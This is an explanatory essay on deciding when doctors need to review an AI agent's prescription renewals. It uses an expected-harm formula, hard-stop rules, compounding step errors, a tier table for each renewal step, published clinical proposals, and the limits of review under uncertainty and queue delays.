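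Review after the fact can raise r. If a doctor checks each renewal before the patient collects the tablets, r might rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Prior approval would then prevent only 0.1 units of harm per order, although the later review also takes a doctor's time.

The idea goes back at least to *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000), which compared people and machines by the expected cost of their misses and false alarms. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar formula for software that reads financial documents. By that formula, review is worthwhile only if the software's error rate is higher than the error rate left after review, plus the cost of a review divided by the loss from an error.

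This second version makes it easier to see that review can add errors when the agent is better than its reviewer. If the agent gets 0.9 percent of orders wrong, and 1 percent are wrong after review because the reviewer has changed some good ones, then review isn't worth doing even if it is free. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) found this effect in a simulation with environmental data, in which software passed its difficult cases to a simulated reviewer. Overall accuracy was 92.7 percent without review. It fell to 91.3 percent with a reviewer who was right 90 percent of the time and rose to 93.6 percent with one who was right 95 percent of the time.

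Reviewers also do not have to check everything. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked for planted errors in drafts written by AI. Each lookup took three minutes, and a missed error wasted ten hours. Nine lookups caught every error, so a full check takes 27 minutes and saves time only if more than 4.5 percent of drafts contain an error (27 ÷ 600). A single lookup caught 32 percent of the errors, so by the same arithmetic it saves time if more than about 1.6 percent of drafts contain one. The test included only 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups, but the principle should carry over to renewals. A doctor who opens the latest kidney test may get much of the benefit of rereading the whole chart.

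### When a review is not enough

The formula helps decide whether to review an agent's actions or let them through, but not whether the agent should have the job at all. In the example with a weak reviewer, approval wasn't worthwhile, but that doesn't make full automation safe. Without review, the agent would cause one unit of expected harm per action (0.02 × 0.5 × 100), which is more than three times the cost of the review.

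If H rises to 1,000, even the weak reviewer becomes worthwhile, because the review now prevents one unit of harm per action. But the agent's errors would cause ten units per action without review, so nine remain. A clinic that looked only at the formula would require a doctor's signature and keep using the agent despite the remaining harm.

When a reviewer is likely to miss errors that could cause severe harm, the task needs a better check or should not be delegated to an agent. The clinic could give the doctor the test results, limit each order to a few days' supply, or keep the task with a person. Before keeping it with a person, the clinic should estimate how much harm clinicians' own mistakes cause when they do the whole task themselves.

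In *VITAL*, a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) likewise count oversight as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. They also rate an agent's risk before considering any human review, so that a company cannot make a dangerous agent look safe by adding an approval button.

#### Harms that need a hard stop

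Some errors are so serious that the agent should never be able to make them, however well it performs on average. A fixed rule can often prevent these with little downside. If almost no patient could need the blocked order, f is close to zero, and if the rule runs in milliseconds, so is c. By the formula, the rule is then worth using even if the error is extremely rare.

*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) gives two examples of orders an agent should not be able to place for kidney patients: potassium when the patient's level is already above 5.5 mEq/L, and drugs that damage the kidneys when a standard measure of kidney function is below 30.

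Doctors sometimes have to give such a patient a drug that can damage the kidneys. But a hard stop on the agent can still let the doctor write the order herself. An agent's limits can therefore be much tighter than those in a hospital's ordering system, where a blocked order may delay urgent treatment, as it did in the Penn Medicine trial.

The software also has to apply its rules in the right order. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking first for actions that the system must always block, then for those it may always allow, and sending everything else to a person. If the system checked for allowed actions first, a rule that allowed all "unchanged renewals" could release a drug that had become dangerous for the patient.

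### How errors build up over many steps

An agent may take many steps before it produces an order, and p depends on all of them. If 20 steps each succeed 99 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all 20 succeed about 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). For all 20 to succeed 99 percent of the time, each would have to succeed about 99.95 percent of the time.

The errors are rarely independent. All 20 steps could succeed as often as 99 percent of the time if the same bad photograph causes every failure, but would succeed only 80 percent of the time if no two failures ever happen together. Many failures are also harmless, such as a search that the agent has to repeat. The 82 percent figure is therefore a reason for caution about long tasks, not a prediction of how many patients an agent would harm.

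A separate check that caught and corrected half the errors at each step would raise the chance of complete success from 82 to about 90 percent. Cutting the task to ten steps would have the same effect. Ngo, Tian and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* that the best design is often the simplest one that can do the job safely.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works out how this should affect the amount of review. If unreviewed actions do not affect one another, the policy with the lowest total cost is to review all actions or none. But if errors spread from one unreviewed action to the next, each additional unreviewed action adds more harm than the last, and reviewing only some actions can cost least. In the paper's example, harm per action starts at a third of the cost of a review, and the best policy is to review about a fifth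 of actions. That fraction depends on an assumed rate of spread, so it is not a target.

The calculation treats actions as interchangeable, but in a prescription renewal, an early misreading affects every later step. So checking the drug and dose against the pharmacy's records at the start is more useful than checking them at the end.

### A prescription renewal, step by step

The same agent can have different permissions at different steps. For example, according to Holland & Knight, August AI's planned service has to verify the patient's identity and screen for suicidal thoughts. These tasks need very different amounts of judgement.

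The table applies the method to a renewal like the one for the patient's blood-pressure tablet. "Human only" means a person makes the decision, though the agent may collect information for it.

| Step | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the patient's identity | Full automation, with failures going to a person | Software can match documents, but genuine patients will sometimes fail |
| Match the label to pharmacy records | Full automation, with mismatches going to a person | Nothing has reached the patient yet |
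| Check the formulary and fixed limits | Full automation, with hard stops | The rules leave nothing to judge |
| Ask about symptoms, other drugs and pregnancy | Review after the fact, on a sample | A sample can reveal questions that patients misunderstand |
| Respond to chest pain or suicidal thoughts | Human only, with an immediate alert | A wrong response could be fatal |
| Retrieve test results and check interactions | Full automation, with missing tests going to a clinician | Software can tell that a required result is absent |
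| Renew a low-risk drug when the information is complete | Review after the fact, once the agent has proved reliable | Errors do little harm, and a doctor can usually correct them |
| Renew a higher-risk drug | Prior approval, with the patient's record | Lasting harm may come before anyone notices |
| Change, replace or stop a drug | Human only | This is a new treatment decision |
| Refuse a renewal | Human only | Going without the drug may also cause harm |
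| Send the approved order | Full automation | Software can confirm that nobody has altered it |
| Dispense the drug | Prior approval by a pharmacist | This is often the last professional check |
| Send reminders and collect new results | Full automation | A mistaken reminder is easy to correct |
| Act on an abnormal result | Human only | The patient may need a different dose or urgent care |

Most of the fully automated steps compare two pieces of data, which software does well. They also come before the order or carry out a decision that somebody has already made. The identity check is the main one people may try to cheat, so its operator should test it with forged documents and borrowed pill bottles as well as honest mistakes.

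The hardest step to assign is the renewal itself. These invented values show how the answer could change from one patient to another, with f, W and c as before:

| Renewal | p | d | r | H | Harm prevented by approval | Cost of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antihistamine | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Blood-pressure tablet, recent normal kidney test | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 40 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
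| Blood-pressure tablet, no kidney test | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 40 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Anticoagulant | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 300 | 2.10 | 0.30 |

Approval is clearly worthwhile for the anticoagulant and clearly not for the antihistamine. In the third row, the agent is much more likely to be wrong because there is no kidney test, but a doctor who has no test either will catch few of its errors. Approval is therefore not worthwhile by the formula, even though the unreviewed renewals would cause 1.2 units of harm each. The patient needs a blood test, perhaps with a week's tablets to cover the wait.

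There is no reliable estimate of p for a new agent, so every renewal should require prior approval at first. The operator can then relax the review for one group of drugs at a time. Antihistamines could move to later review fairly soon, while anticoagulants would still require prior approval unless there were much better evidence. Doctronic's agreement instead counts patients across the whole formulary.

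The Utah Medical Board (2026) would presumably object to the first half of that, since it argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment. That position is sensible for an anticoagulant, but it is hard to see what a reassessment would achieve for an antihistamine that many patients can buy without a prescription.

### How published proposals divide the work

Several groups have proposed similar tiers, and most are stricter about prescribing. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez (2026), writing from a hospital in Costa Rica, reject autonomous prescribing. They argue that human review should increase as the possible harm becomes more severe and less reversible, and as the patient becomes harder to monitor.

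They would let AI support lower-risk work, such as summarising drug histories, spotting missing tests and drafting information for patients. A pharmacist and a prescriber would have to approve any decision to start, substitute or stop a drug, choose an antimicrobial or change a dose. Their list of high-risk treatments includes anticoagulants, opioids, chemotherapy and children's doses.

The editorial does not name unchanged renewals in either group, but it calls for professional review before medication-related actions proceed. It therefore differs from the table above mainly on low-risk renewals. Its best argument is that success in simulations does not establish safety in a clinic, where records are incomplete and staff are busy. One agent it discusses, MIRA, prescribed drugs in a simulated record system and was least accurate at specifying the route, such as by mouth or by injection. The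 editorial is right that nobody has yet shown that such agents can prescribe safely on their own.

But the list of high-risk treatments from Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues also includes insulin, which pumps already adjust automatically. They are writing about clinical agents, not pumps, so this doesn't directly contradict them, but it suggests that a drug's name is a poor basis for a permanent ban. The quality of the feedback also matters. They describe their framework as a proposal that nobody has validated prospectively.

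Other proposals draw the line in much the same place:

- Thongprayoon and colleagues would let an agent monitor laboratory results and prepare drafts automatically. A clinician would confirm proposed changes to medication, and would alone decide whether to start or stop drugs that suppress the immune system.
- Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, describe an agent that follows a warfarin patient's blood tests and raises alerts, but needs human consent before any change of dose.
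- *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for coordinating care, reserves unsupervised action for defined, low-risk administrative tasks.
- Ngo and colleagues would let an agent share out routine cases among pathologists, but would have a person approve the message and recipient before it sends a significant diagnosis outside the department.

Burugupalli and colleagues instead calculate a score. They rate the agent's autonomy from 1 to 10, then multiply by factors for reversibility, transparency and impact on patients. An agent that sends renewals by itself might score 7 × 1.25 × 1 × 3 = 26.25, which is "very high". A separate rule raises the rating to "critical" because the agent acts on its own in direct patient care. If the agent only recommended renewals, it might score 5 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 15, and the rules would make its rating "very high".

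An advantage of the score is that a company can't avoid the top category by promising human review. But an agent that renewed only antihistamines would be "critical", the same as one that renewed anticoagulants. Burugupalli and colleagues describe their multipliers as illustrative and designed the framework for drug development. It helps decide how much evidence to demand, but it is too coarse to decide which steps of a renewal to automate.

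Clinicians who would have to work with these agents are even more cautious. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs. For patients without complex conditions, 23.5 percent supported autonomous refills of low-risk drugs, and 5 percent or less supported autonomous new prescriptions or refills of high-risk drugs. The clinicians ranked the tasks in much the same order as the formula, but most opposed automating even the safest one. They came mainly from one university hospital system, and their opposition does not show that autonomous low-risk refills would be dangerous. The broad agreement among the published proposals does not show that their tiers are safe either, because experts can share an untested assumption.

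### Where the method can go wrong

#### Uncertain inputs

Nobody knows most of these values precisely. In Utah, doctors objected to 9 percent of the renewals that Doctronic's agent recommended, and second doctors upheld about a third of those objections. So p would be about 3 percent if only the upheld objections were errors, and 9 percent if all of them were. Neither figure includes errors the doctors missed.

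With the other example values unchanged, approval would prevent 0.75 to 2.25 units of harm per renewal, and its drawbacks would amount to about 0.3, so it would be worthwhile across the whole range. If the doctors caught only a tenth of the errors, approval would prevent 0.15 to 0.45 units, and whether it was worthwhile would depend on p. The clinic would therefore learn more by measuring what share of errors its doctors catch than by arguing about the agent's accuracy.

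Setting the harm values takes moral judgement as well as measurement, because data alone cannot settle how many delayed renewals are as bad as one serious bleed. For *DelegationBench* (2026), three computer science students judged whether an agent should act or hold back in 156 situations. Their agreement was only 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A clinic should publish the values it chooses so that doctors and patients can challenge them.

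An average p also hides differences between patients. If 1,000 renewals contain 20 errors, and about 15 of those are among the 100 cases where the agent is least confident, only those 100 would be worth reviewing. This works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated, so that it is right about 98 percent of the time when it reports 98 percent confidence. LaRocco and colleagues note that language models tend to be overconfident. Two thirds of the clinicians they surveyed would not let AI agents prescribe without a calibrated way of passing uncertain cases to a person.

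#### Errors that the agent and the reviewer share

A reviewer who catches most planted errors may still miss most of the agent's real ones. Suppose a doctor catches 80 percent of wrong doses but none of the errors caused by a diagnosis the patient forgot to mention. If these missing diagnoses cause three quarters of the agent's harmful errors and wrong doses make up the rest, the doctor's true catch rate is 20 percent, which is too low to justify approval in the original example.

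Agreement between the agent and its reviewers cannot reveal this. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives the example of an invented conference where three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers and human experts accept 120 of those. The AI reviewers may have found every good paper or as few as 13 percent of them, because no expert has looked at the other 800. The solution is to check a random sample of the rest. For renewals, that means sampling the ones that the agent and its reviewers all approved.

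Using a second AI model as the reviewer creates the same risk. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own work detected the most errors but did not improve final accuracy, partly because of false rejections. A cheaper model from a different family produced the largest gain. A clinic choosing a model as reviewer should therefore measure f as carefully as d.

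#### A wider formulary

Every value in the formula can change when an agent starts handling a new drug. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add some injectable drugs, including GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and weight loss, once the system has proved safe. Patients often start GLP-1 drugs at a low dose and increase it in stages, so a request for more of the drug may involve a change of dose, which the table reserves for a person.

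The overall error rate can hide a high error rate for a newly added drug. If an agent handles 10,000 renewals with a 1 percent error rate and its operator adds 500 for a new drug with a 10 percent error rate, the overall rate rises only to 1.4 percent, but the new drug accounts for a third of all errors. Operators should calculate p separately for each group of drugs and begin each new group with prior approval. Dinc and Ardic also want formal validation before anyone widens an agent's scope.

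There should also be a way to reduce an agent's permissions. *ClinGuard* proposes a circuit breaker that reduces an agent's autonomy after near misses or unusual patterns of agreement, and sends the remaining work to people. This is a good safeguard if people are available to do that work, but a clinic that had cut its reviewing staff after automating renewals would have nobody to take over.

#### Harm from delayed treatment

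A patient who has run out of an anticoagulant could have a stroke after a gap of a few days, whereas the example assumed that a wrongly blocked patient merely waits. If W rises from 1 to 10, the burden of approval rises from 0.3 to about 1.2 units, and prior approval is no longer worthwhile, even though the harm of a wrong renewal is still 100.

This is a reason to make review faster, but not necessarily to remove it. A pharmacist's emergency supply can protect the patient while a doctor decides. Medical Economics (2026) reports that Doctronic offers free video visits. These should also reduce W if patients can get one soon enough.

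Review causes longer delays when reviewers are busier. *Queue & AI* (2026) points out that each minute spent checking one item delays everything behind it. In a standard queueing model, a doctor who can review 30 renewals an hour and receives 25 would finish each one an average of 12 minutes after it arrived. If she received 29, the average would be an hour. A clinic can therefore reduce delays considerably by taking a few low-risk renewals out of the queue. It can also move patients with the fewest tablets left to the front.
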